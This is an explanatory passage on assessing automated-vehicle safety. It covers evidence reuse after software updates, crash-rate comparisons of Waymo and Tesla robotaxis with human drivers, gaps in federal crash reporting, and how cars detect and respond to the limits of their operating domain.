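A change in how people use software can be as dangerous as a change in the code. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015) discusses the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s that gave several patients massive overdoses. Its makers had reused software from an older machine that had hardware safety locks, which the Therac-25 lacked. In one of the faults, a counter occasionally overflowed to zero, which made the software skip a safety check. Before the first accident, the machines had run for perhaps ten machine-years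 in total without one. By the mileage formula, that record could rule out only accident rates above one every 3.3 machine-years.

The simplest of several ways developers address this is regression testing, in which they run the new version through all the situations that earlier versions handled correctly. If it passes 100,000 representative scenarios, its failure rate in similar situations is probably below 3 in 100,000. Regression testing catches many accidental changes, but it doesn't show how the new version behaves in situations outside the test set. The failure rate estimate is also too optimistic if developers have repeatedly adjusted the software until it passed those tests.

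Engineers also have to decide which other evidence to renew after a change. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes annotating each piece of evidence so that a program can flag those a change has put in doubt. In conventional software, a change to the braking code might not affect the evidence about the door locks. But retraining a neural network can alter its response to every image, so little of the earlier evidence may still be valid.

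In re-simulation, engineers replay sensor signals from earlier road drives through the new software and check what it detects and decides. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common industry practice and say that, if the replay is validated, developers don't need a separate road test for every software change. The same doesn't apply to hardware changes, because even a new mounting position can affect what a sensor detects.

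Replay is most convincing for testing perception, since the software can't alter what the sensors recorded. It is weaker for testing driving decisions. If the new version brakes a second earlier than the old one did, the rest of the recording no longer matches what would have happened. Engineers then have to simulate where the car would have gone and how other road users would have reacted, so they are relying on the simulator again.

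The remaining reply is an argument that the new version is no worse than the old one. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much new driving this leaves, again for the claim that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. The old version has driven 69 million miles without a death:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | New miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
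| 80% | 170 million |

At 80%, the new version needs more driving than the old one did, even though the assessor thinks it is probably at least as safe. This is because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal, while confidence in the new one rests only on its resemblance to the old. A longer record for the old version doesn't always help, because the least favourable prior includes a small chance that the old version was almost perfect and the update made it worse. An extremely long clean record makes that possibility more likely.

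The calculation does not show how to reach 99% confidence. That confidence would also have to hold across repeated updates. If each monthly update has an independent 99% chance of being no worse than the last, the chance that none of the 12 updates in a year makes the car worse is 89%.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) finds that old evidence is worth considerably less than new evidence even when the software stays the same. In its example, a car moves from winter to summer driving in one city, and the share of difficult scenarios falls from 14% to 9%. Given 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

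Chambers goes too far if he means that old evidence becomes worthless. A recording of a pedestrian in fog is still a useful test for the next version, and some of the record of an emergency-braking system still counts if that system is unchanged. Even that record must be used carefully, because new driving software may get the car into situations that the braking system has not faced before. Chambers is right, though, that developers can't simply add together the miles of successive versions. Strigini defends the mileage calculation on the grounds that it shows the best case. A record that is too short to support the claim even when nothing has changed can't support it after a change.

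Developers can also release each update in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that when regulators certify an airliner, they need confidence only in a small fleet's first six months of operation. If those months pass safely, they provide evidence for the next six, when more aircraft are flying. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues that adapts this idea to automated vehicles.

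With a flat prior, the calculation is simple:

probability that the next *m* miles are free of crashes = *n* / (*n* + *m*)

where *n* is the number of crash-free miles so far. After a million crash-free miles on a new version, the chance of another 100,000 is 91%. After 10 million, the same 91% applies to the next million. Staged release limits how many people a bad update can hurt, but it can't reveal rare faults early. A fault that causes one crash every ten million miles has a 90% chance of staying hidden for the first million.

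## Measuring crash rates in service

Crashes on public roads are the most direct evidence of how safe a driverless fleet is. Comparing the fleet with human drivers requires the number of crashes and miles driven for both. Researchers can count each of these in several ways, and some combinations of methods reverse the result.

### Making the counts comparable

US data on crashes of automated vehicles comes from NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021, the order has required companies to report crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. According to *Rise of the machines*, a study for IIHS (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), any physical contact counted until June 2025, and one report concerned a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human crash data comes mainly from the police, and drivers in California and Texas generally have to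 report a crash only if it injures someone or causes at least $1,000 of damage.

The usual solution is to compare only outcomes that both sets of records capture fairly well, such as injuries and airbag deployments. The human injury rate still needs correcting for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so researchers divide the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

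As with fatal crashes, the human benchmark has to count every vehicle involved, because a robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes. According to Waymo, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Using the lower figure as the benchmark would make a robotaxi look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

Location matters just as much. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their citywide average is 2. A robotaxi that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with a human rate of 5.

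Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, but the comparison omits crashes that a robotaxi causes without touching anything, such as when it makes another car swerve into a tree. This is because police records don't count vehicles that made no contact.

The RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), published in 2025 by researchers from Waymo, IIHS and other organisations, sets out these requirements. It also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles per crash removes a quarter of the crashes, while the same 250,000-mile increase from 250,000 to 500,000 removes half.

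### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles, meaning miles with no human behind the wheel. Its public data hub compares crashes on those miles with human driving on surface streets in the same cities:

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
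| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

The crash counts are calculated from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals are exact Poisson intervals for those counts and treat the human benchmark as certain, so they account for chance variation in the number of Waymo crashes but not for a poorly chosen benchmark.

The serious-injury figure depends on police reports, which Waymo requests for each possible case. If a report hasn't arrived by publication, Waymo marks the case as unknown. Three more serious crashes would double the count, although the reduction would still be 90%. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for unreported serious crashes, so the benchmark may be slightly too low, which would understate the reduction.

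Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Over the same distance, human drivers would be expected to have about 10 such crashes in Los Angeles but only 1.9 in Atlanta. A fleet no safer than human drivers would therefore have a 15% chance of recording none in Atlanta.

A robotaxi can drive empty, which lowers the number of people a crash can injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes in their study involved an empty car. Empty cars can't explain most of the drop in injuries, because airbag deployments fell by as much, and Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

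The comparison also averages over every software version since driverless service began. Most of the miles are recent, but a problem introduced by the latest release would barely affect the average.

Another objection is that robotaxis are compared with average drivers, who are sometimes drunk, although taxi drivers on shift usually aren't. Fortune (2026) quotes David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, who argues that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Waymo replies that it is trying to measure how its cars change the current level of safety, and that no public crash and mileage data exist for taxi drivers or for sober drivers across a wide range of outcomes.

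Insurance records partly address this objection. A study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, with Waymo, covered 25.3 million driverless miles. It found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so newer safety equipment explains little of Waymo's advantage. An earlier Swiss Re study of 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property damage claims and no bodily injury claims.

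### The IIHS recount

Teoh and colleagues addressed the reporting problem by removing trivial crashes from the robotaxi total rather than adding missing crashes to the human total. They began with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024 and merged duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded about a quarter of these because the incident wasn't on a public road, wasn't a crash, or happened with the automation off.

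The three researchers then read the remaining 736 narratives and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. At least two of them had to agree. They answered yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, and counted both groups.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage for those years, so the rates cover Waymo alone. It had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles in the same areas and years, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

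The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement of what people would report:

| Driverless Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Definitely or maybe reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All in the sample | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

Counting all 372 would be clearly unfair, because it would compare light contacts with crashes that people reported to the police. Choosing between 25 and 64 is harder, and the cautious decision was to use 64, which includes the doubtful cases.

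Teoh and colleagues also checked their coding against mentions of police involvement in the federal data. The police were involved in 68% of the crashes coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". They take this as a sign that their estimate is conservative, but the "no" group is so large that 16% of it is about 92 crashes. The police were involved in around 180 of the 736 crashes, slightly more than the 159 the researchers counted. Scaling up Waymo's crash count to match would reduce its advantage from 68% to about 64%.

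Data on crash types help show whether robotaxis get hit from behind more often because they brake unexpectedly. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40% less often than human drivers, with an interval from 65% less often to 3% more often. That interval is too wide to prove an improvement, but it rules out a doubling. The estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but it was based on three crashes. The much larger sample on Waymo's hub has 9 crashes with cyclist injuries, compared with 65 expected.

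The IIHS study and Waymo's hub are only partly independent of each other. IIHS paid for its study, while Waymo produced the hub, and Waymo's researchers wrote the peer-reviewed papers behind the hub's method. Those papers covered 7.1 million and then 56.7 million miles. However, both analyses use crash reports that Waymo filed and miles that Waymo counted, and two of the three IIHS researchers wrote the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff.

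### How much depends on the benchmark

The IIHS results vary widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was higher, by 3% in the paper and 4% in IIHS's summary.

The Austin figure means very little, because it compares two Waymo crashes with an expected 1.9. In San Francisco, Waymo had 25 crashes against an expected 38, which gives an interval from 4% to 58% lower. Many minor human crashes there also seem to be missing from the data, since 53% of police-reported human crashes in San Francisco involve injuries, compared with only 29% in Phoenix. Waymo's injury crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate, but it had only five such crashes.

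Waymo's hub gives the opposite impression, showing its best injury-crash results in San Francisco. The next table compares the hub's benchmark with the human injury rate from IIHS, which has been raised by 47% to account for unreported crashes. All rates are injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers (Waymo) | Human drivers (IIHS, corrected) | Reduction using each benchmark |
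|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.96 | 71%, 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 2.54 | 65%, 66% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 2.09 | 84%, 75% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.87 | 90%, 64% |

The two benchmarks almost match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is 3.6 times as high as the one from Teoh and colleagues. Geography is probably the main reason. Teoh and colleagues took their human crash rate from the whole urban area, including Oakland and other surrounding places, while Waymo drove roughly within San Francisco itself. Waymo also weights its benchmark towards the districts where its cars drive most.

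This city has a large effect on the overall result because it accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. Across the four cities, the injury-crash rate of Waymo's cars is 82% lower than that of human drivers with Waymo's benchmarks, and still 68% lower with the corrected IIHS rates. Waymo's method is better in principle because crowded streets are more dangerous, but the 82% figure depends on how well Waymo has modelled the risk in one city.

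Neither benchmark accounts for the time of day. Waymo says crash rates are generally higher late at night, but the human mileage data comes only as annual averages. None of the cities gets much snow, so the comparison can't show how the cars would perform in snow.

### Tesla's three million miles

Tesla published its first safety report on driverless taxis in October 2026. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), the report covers 3.1 million miles driven between 22 January and 18 October with no employee in the car. Tesla reports no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. It estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes, 4.1 crashes with airbag deployments and 0.52 collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over the same distance.

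If Tesla's cars were only as safe as human drivers, the chance of no injury crashes would be e^(−9.1), or about 1 in 9,000. On those figures, the record is good evidence that Tesla's cars injure people less often than human drivers do, but it is almost no evidence about serious injuries. At Waymo's benchmark of 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 0.65 such crashes over the same distance, so a fleet with the same rate would have a 52% chance of having none. Ruling out the human rate with 95% confidence would take about 14 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

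The zero also depends on Tesla's definition, which counts injuries only in crashes where the robotaxi made the first contact. Tesla Mag describes a crash that this definition excludes, in which another vehicle hit an SUV and pushed it into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign. The SUV's occupant went to hospital. Waymo's rules would count that crash, because someone was hurt and the robotaxi was hit.

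Federal records appear to include the same crash. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 robotaxi crashes up to September, 24 of them without a safety monitor in the car. One of those 24 put someone in hospital. One injury crash instead of none is still far fewer than Tesla's expected 9.1. If 9.1 were the right expectation, the chance of one or fewer would be about 1 in 900.

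But Tesla's estimate is also open to question. In the IIHS data, human drivers in Austin, where Tesla drove two-thirds of its miles, had 1.42 police-reported injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, they would have had 4.4 over Tesla's distance, and the chance of one or fewer is about 7%. The result therefore no longer meets the usual 95% standard, although correcting for unreported crashes would strengthen it again. Tesla's operating hours may also have lowered its crash rate. In early September its service ran from 6 am to 10 pm, according to Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* (2026), so it missed the late-night hours when human crash rates are higher.

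The record is also very new. Tesla passed one million driverless miles only at the start of September, so about two-thirds of the distance came in the last six or seven weeks. The crash records that Motorhead examined stop at the end of September, so they leave out roughly the last million miles.

Tesla's reported driverless crashes per mile fell by more than half after July. Motorhead, a critic of Tesla, is wrong to say that robotaxi crashes have risen faster than miles driven. There were 9 driverless crashes from May to July and 15 in August and September, but Tesla had driven about 380,000 driverless miles by late July and drove roughly 1.6 million more by the end of September.

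*Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) compares Tesla's nine reported crashes in about 500,000 miles in 2025 with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers. This sets all of Tesla's reported crashes against only police-reported human ones, the same mismatch that would have made Waymo look worse than human drivers in the IIHS data. It also counts crashed vehicles for Tesla but crashes for human drivers. If 22% of Tesla's reports were serious enough for the police, as in the IIHS sample, about two of the nine would count. That is 4 per million miles, close to the national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The true share could be higher, because the 2025 rule change had already removed many trivial incidents. Two crashes are far too few to show whether the cars were better or worse than human drivers, and the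 cars still had safety monitors.

### Why deaths are still too few to compare

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. According to IIHS data, human drivers in the four urban areas had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have about six such involvements over Waymo's 271.3 million miles.

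The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two fatal crashes during the period in Waymo's main cities and states. In San Francisco, at least five vehicles and an empty Waymo were involved in a collision. In Arizona, a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was thrown into the road. Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in either crash. A third fatal crash, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the hub's data.

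Two fatal crashes against six expected is encouraging, but the 95% interval runs from 96% fewer than human drivers to 21% more. The large reduction in serious injuries doesn't resolve this uncertainty. Waymo's serious-injury category includes deaths, so two of the three crashes in it may have been fatal, compared with only about one in ten for human drivers. With numbers this small, the difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that deaths have also fallen by 95%.

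### Disengagements and supervised miles

A disengagement occurs when a test driver takes over or the system hands back control. Developers have often cited miles per disengagement as a sign of progress, because disengagements are common enough to measure long before a company has recorded many crashes.

Disengagement counts are hard to interpret because a takeover doesn't show what the car would have done next. Suppose one company tells its drivers to intervene whenever they feel uneasy, and they take over 100 times in 100,000 miles. Simulation later shows that two of those takeovers prevented a crash. A second company tells its drivers to wait as long as possible, and they take over ten times in the same distance, preventing five crashes. The second company has a tenth as many disengagements, but its software would have crashed more than twice as often. Publishing a ranking based on these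 counts would also reward companies for discouraging takeovers, which makes testing more dangerous. The measure can't be used at all once the human driver leaves the car.

A related problem is that a vehicle's performance with a safety driver won't necessarily predict its performance without one, according to Understanding Robots. Tesla reports 2.9 million miles between major collisions for its supervised software, compared with 505,000 for all US drivers, according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. That result reflects the combined performance of the software and an alert human. The human also chooses when to switch the software on, and may well avoid using it in bad weather or on difficult streets.

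Tesla acknowledges that differences in reporting, estimates of unreported crashes and the mix of vehicles could skew the US average up or down. Motorhead notes that city driving rose from 36% of the supervised miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026, so even a change in Tesla's own crash rate may reflect a different mix of roads.

### What federal reports leave out

The Standing General Order requires companies to report crashes, but its most serious omission is mileage, which no national rule requires them to report. Teoh and colleagues counted the driverless crashes that people would definitely or possibly have reported to the police, and found 41 for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 64 for Waymo. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from these figures which company was safer. The same applies to Amazon's Zoox, which had 18 crashes in California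 in 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Companies that publish mileage voluntarily also decide when to start and what to include. Tesla's 3.1 million miles exclude trips with safety monitors, and crashes involving its test cars appear in a separate federal dataset for driver assistance. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) lists four September crashes of Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi in that dataset, two of them with minor injuries. A test driver was on board in all four, so it is reasonable to leave them out of a driverless record, but the public has no mileage figure for those tests.

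Redaction removes much of the remaining detail. Nearly all the narratives that Teoh and colleagues read were partly blacked out, and a few were blacked out entirely. Tesla withheld its narratives for a long time as confidential business information. When some became public, they showed that remote workers had been driving the cars in at least two crashes. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that one worker drove up a kerb into a metal fence and another hit a barricade at a construction site.

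Motorhead now counts five Tesla crashes that happened while a person was driving the car remotely. Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged in all five, and for two of them it mentioned the remote driver only in the narrative. The federal form also groups remote driving with remote assistance. Someone using the form alone could therefore blame the software for a human's mistake, or credit it with a trip that a human completed.

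Changes to the reporting order also make crash rates harder to compare over time. The Los Angeles Times reports that Waymo's crash rate fell from about 57 per million miles in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Some of that decline may be real, but the threshold for reporting minor damage rose in June 2025.

The system also relies on companies to report honestly. In 2024, Cruise accepted a consent order from NHTSA after failing to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. It is easier for a company to leave out details or describe damage vaguely than to hide a serious crash that police, passengers and bystanders may have seen.

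Teoh and colleagues want companies to report miles by month, place and mode of operation, with remote driving recorded separately. They also want injury categories that match police records and one main record per crash. Without these changes, reading every crash narrative will become impractical as fleets grow.

### Dangerous driving that injures nobody

Even complete crash data would miss some dangerous behaviour. NHTSA is examining reports that Tesla's robotaxis broke speed limits near schools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026). None of the incidents involved a collision or an injury, so they don't add to a crash rate, even though speeding near schools clearly risks harm.

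Other incidents appear in the federal database but not in comparisons with human drivers. AutoGuide reports that in September 2026 a Tesla robotaxi carrying a passenger drove over a raised concrete edge in a parking lot, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off a kerb, all at no more than 3 mph. Nobody was hurt. The IIHS method would probably exclude this incident because of where it began or how slight the damage was. But a car that crosses a sidewalk without recognising it has made an error that could kill someone when the sidewalk is busier.

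Repeated minor crashes can also reveal a specific fault that engineers can fix, even though each one might look trivial in a total for all severities. Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars in 2025 because their software let them drive into chains, gates and other barriers, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

Crash rates miss some of the harm that stopped robotaxis can cause. Waymo's comparison includes crashes in which someone hits a robotaxi stopped in the road, but if the robotaxi blocks an ambulance and a patient reaches hospital ten minutes late, no crash database records the delay. The Los Angeles Times reports that residents and policymakers are concerned about interference with emergency services, among other things, and that San Diego's council has asked California for authority over when and how robotaxis operate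 in the city. A city could track such incidents per robotaxi mile, but it would need the companies' mileage and would have trouble finding a comparable rate for human drivers.

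## Setting operating limits and acting when they are reached

A fleet's crash record applies only to the conditions inside its operational design domain (ODD). To stay within that domain, a car has to detect that it is reaching a limit and respond without creating a new danger.

### Writing limits that software can check

Engineers write an ODD as a list of attributes, such as road type and rainfall, with the permitted values for each. The international standard ISO 34503 sorts the attributes into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which include other traffic and the vehicle's own speed. A phrase like "light rain" has to become a number, and the car needs some way to check that number while driving. An invented ODD for a city taxi might include these entries:

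| Attribute | Permitted | How the car checks |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Mapped streets | Position on a stored map |
| Speed | Up to 70 km/h | Wheel sensors |
| Rain | Up to 7 mm per hour | Rain sensor and weather radar |
| Visibility | At least 50 metres | Distance at which the sensors pick up mapped signs and buildings |
| Hours | 6 am to 10 pm | Clock |
| Road works | None | List of planned closures, plus cameras and lidar |

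The data a car looks up can be out of date, for example when a crew closes a lane an hour after the last map update, and the car's own measurements contain errors. If the limit is 7 mm of rain per hour and the rain sensor can read 2 mm per hour too low, the car should respond at a reading of 5. It should return to normal driving only at a lower reading, or it would keep switching back and forth when the rain is close to the threshold.

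Checking each entry separately isn't enough, because a combination of permitted values can be dangerous:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 5 m/s² on a dry road, a car can stop from 70 km/h within 50 metres. If rain reduces the braking to 3 m/s², it needs 73 metres. A car in moderate rain with 50 metres of visibility could therefore meet every limit in the table and still be unable to stop before hitting an object it has just detected. It would have to slow to 57 km/h to stop within the distance it can see.

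GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal by the research group WMG for the guidance on the new UN rules. It would have the guidance cover links between particular values of operational design domain (ODD) attributes, as well as links between the attributes themselves. The UN working group has left a common taxonomy for describing ODDs to a later stage.

### Tesla's closing time

Opening hours are the easiest limit to check, but they can be a poor substitute for the condition that matters. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin ran from 6 am to midnight when it opened in June 2025, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk says Tesla Robotaxi still struggles to see pets at night*. Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi will be a 24/7 service* (2026) reports that the service ran until 2 am for much of the following year, but that by September 2026 it closed at 10 pm.

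On 3 October, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service to 11 pm. Musk said the main remaining problem was avoiding pets that are hard to see at night, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac", the Los Angeles Times reported. He gave no figures and didn't make clear whether the 11 pm limit depends on that work, according to OKdiario's *El robotaxi de Tesla en Austin ya circula hasta las 23:00* (2026).

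The sun sets in Austin shortly after 7 pm in early October, so these cars already drive in the dark for more than three hours. An earlier closing time would reduce the number of dark miles without making each mile safer. A speed limit based on what the cameras can detect would address the risk more directly. If a car first detects a dark animal 20 metres away, it can stop in time on a dry road only if it is travelling at about 43 km/h or less.

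Such a limit would require the car to measure how well its sensors can see. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's supervised driver-assistance system fails to detect lost visibility and warn the driver in time. OKdiario reports that the investigation covers nine crashes and concerns glare, fog and airborne dust. The investigation doesn't cover the robotaxis.

### Trouble inside the written limits

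Even a precise ODD leaves out much of what makes driving difficult. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) gives the example of an ODD limited to straight inner-city roads with one lane each way and parked cars alongside. When a pedestrian is about to step out between two parked cars, every condition in the ODD still holds, but the automated car may be going too fast to stop.

Designers can't list in advance every situation the car can't handle, so the car has to infer some of its limits from what it encounters. Detectors trained to flag unfamiliar input can help, but several Waymo recalls show that a car can either miss a problem or recognise it and still respond wrongly.

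On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but drove on. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation for all 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when and where flooding was likely.

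CBS News reported in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The pause replaced a decision by the car with a limit set in advance, which works only if someone predicts the flood.

Both kinds of failure occurred in freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six cases in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. The software had either missed the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo improved recognition and its advance information about planned closures, changed the priorities, and made the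 cars slow down whenever they detected that they might be in a construction zone.

Freeway service resumed on 25 June, but in early November three Waymos entered another construction closure, on US Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped freeway service across the US and filed another recall while it was still developing a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, but they are still strong evidence against the June remedy, because the same kind of error returned within five months.

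The school-bus failures happened on ordinary streets. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then slowed or stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records 12 related citations and no collisions. The cars had already yielded to the bus, and the error came from a conflict between the rule to stop for it and the rule not to obstruct it, so a detector of unfamiliar objects might not have helped.

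Waymo finished installing a fix for school bus safety violations on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents under review occurred after the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026.

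### How sure the car needs to be

A car rarely knows for certain that it has reached a limit. Whether it should respond depends on the probability of danger, *p*, and on how much harm an unnecessary response would do. If the response would fully prevent the harm, it is worthwhile when

*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × harm from responding needlessly

Suppose entering a construction zone at speed is 100 times as harmful as slowing down for no reason. The car should then slow down once the probability of a construction zone exceeds about 1%. If stopping in a freeway lane is 30 times as harmful as slowing down for no reason, the car should stop only when that probability exceeds 23%. Waymo's decision to make cars slow down when they *may* be in a construction zone follows this logic.

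Engineers often have to choose such thresholds by judgement. *The Safety Shell* (2023) proposes an architecture for handling functional insufficiencies and tests it in scenarios such as a pedestrian crossing near a junction. The tests use a risk threshold of 0.25, which approximates the experimenter's sense of when a risk becomes unreasonable. That is acceptable in an experiment, but a manufacturer would need to connect the threshold to its acceptance criterion.

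### Slowing down and leaving more room

Slowing down is the mildest response, and a car can do it before anything has gone wrong. *A System's Perspective Towards an Architecture Framework for Safe Automated Vehicles* (2018) uses a definition of a safe state that includes driving at a safe speed and distance within the system's functional boundaries, so a car can be in a safe state without stopping.

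Precautionary driving means matching the car's speed and the gaps it leaves to what it can do. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop in time if it is travelling at up to 39 km/h. If poor light means the software needs a second to react, that limit falls to 31 km/h. At 50 km/h, even with the faster reaction, the car would hit the pedestrian at 35 km/h.

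It is hard to decide how often an automated car should slow down for pedestrians who may not be there. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (2023) describes hidden pedestrians as a case of epistemic uncertainty, since the car's sensors can't show whether anyone is behind a parked vehicle. Driving slowly past every row of parked vehicles would hold up traffic and might make other road users less willing to accept automated cars. Public debate hasn't yet produced generally agreed criteria for how much of this risk is acceptable.

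*A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* derives the limits on driving from such criteria, once somebody has chosen them. It considers the car's capabilities, the external conditions, how often particular events happen and how well the people involved can control them. The limits can change with the situation during the journey.

Its 2026 case study simulates a pedestrian jaywalking in front of an automated car while another vehicle follows close behind. Hard braking protects the pedestrian but makes a rear-end collision more likely. In the simulations, setting limits for several levels of injury improved safety. This makes sense because rear-end collisions seldom kill anyone, so a limit on deaths alone would do little to discourage unnecessary hard braking, while a limit on minor injuries would discourage it. Driving more slowly from the start can reduce both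 risks because the car then doesn't need to brake as hard. The study simulates only one conflict, so it is only a demonstration of the method. Three of the researchers work at Zenseact, which develops driving software.

Slowing down can be dangerous when the surrounding traffic is fast. A car that drops to 40 km/h on a freeway because of a false alarm may cause the kind of collision that braking was meant to prevent.

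### Asking a remote worker

A car can request remote assistance when its software has low confidence in how to proceed but the car can wait safely. Remote assistance requires a working connection, an available worker, and a view clear enough for that worker to answer correctly.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that was picking up students, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent a remote worker the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped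 school buses in new incidents*, 2026).

The car was right to stop, and asking for help made the outcome worse. A remote worker's mistake is especially dangerous when it releases a car from a safe stop. One remedy would be to keep the car stationary while its own sensors detect flashing lights, whatever the remote worker says. Cars would sometimes get stuck behind buses with faulty lights, but a delay is much less harmful than hitting a child.

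Remote assistance can also fail when too many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power failure affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many stopped and blocked traffic.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. A surge in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in already congested streets. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

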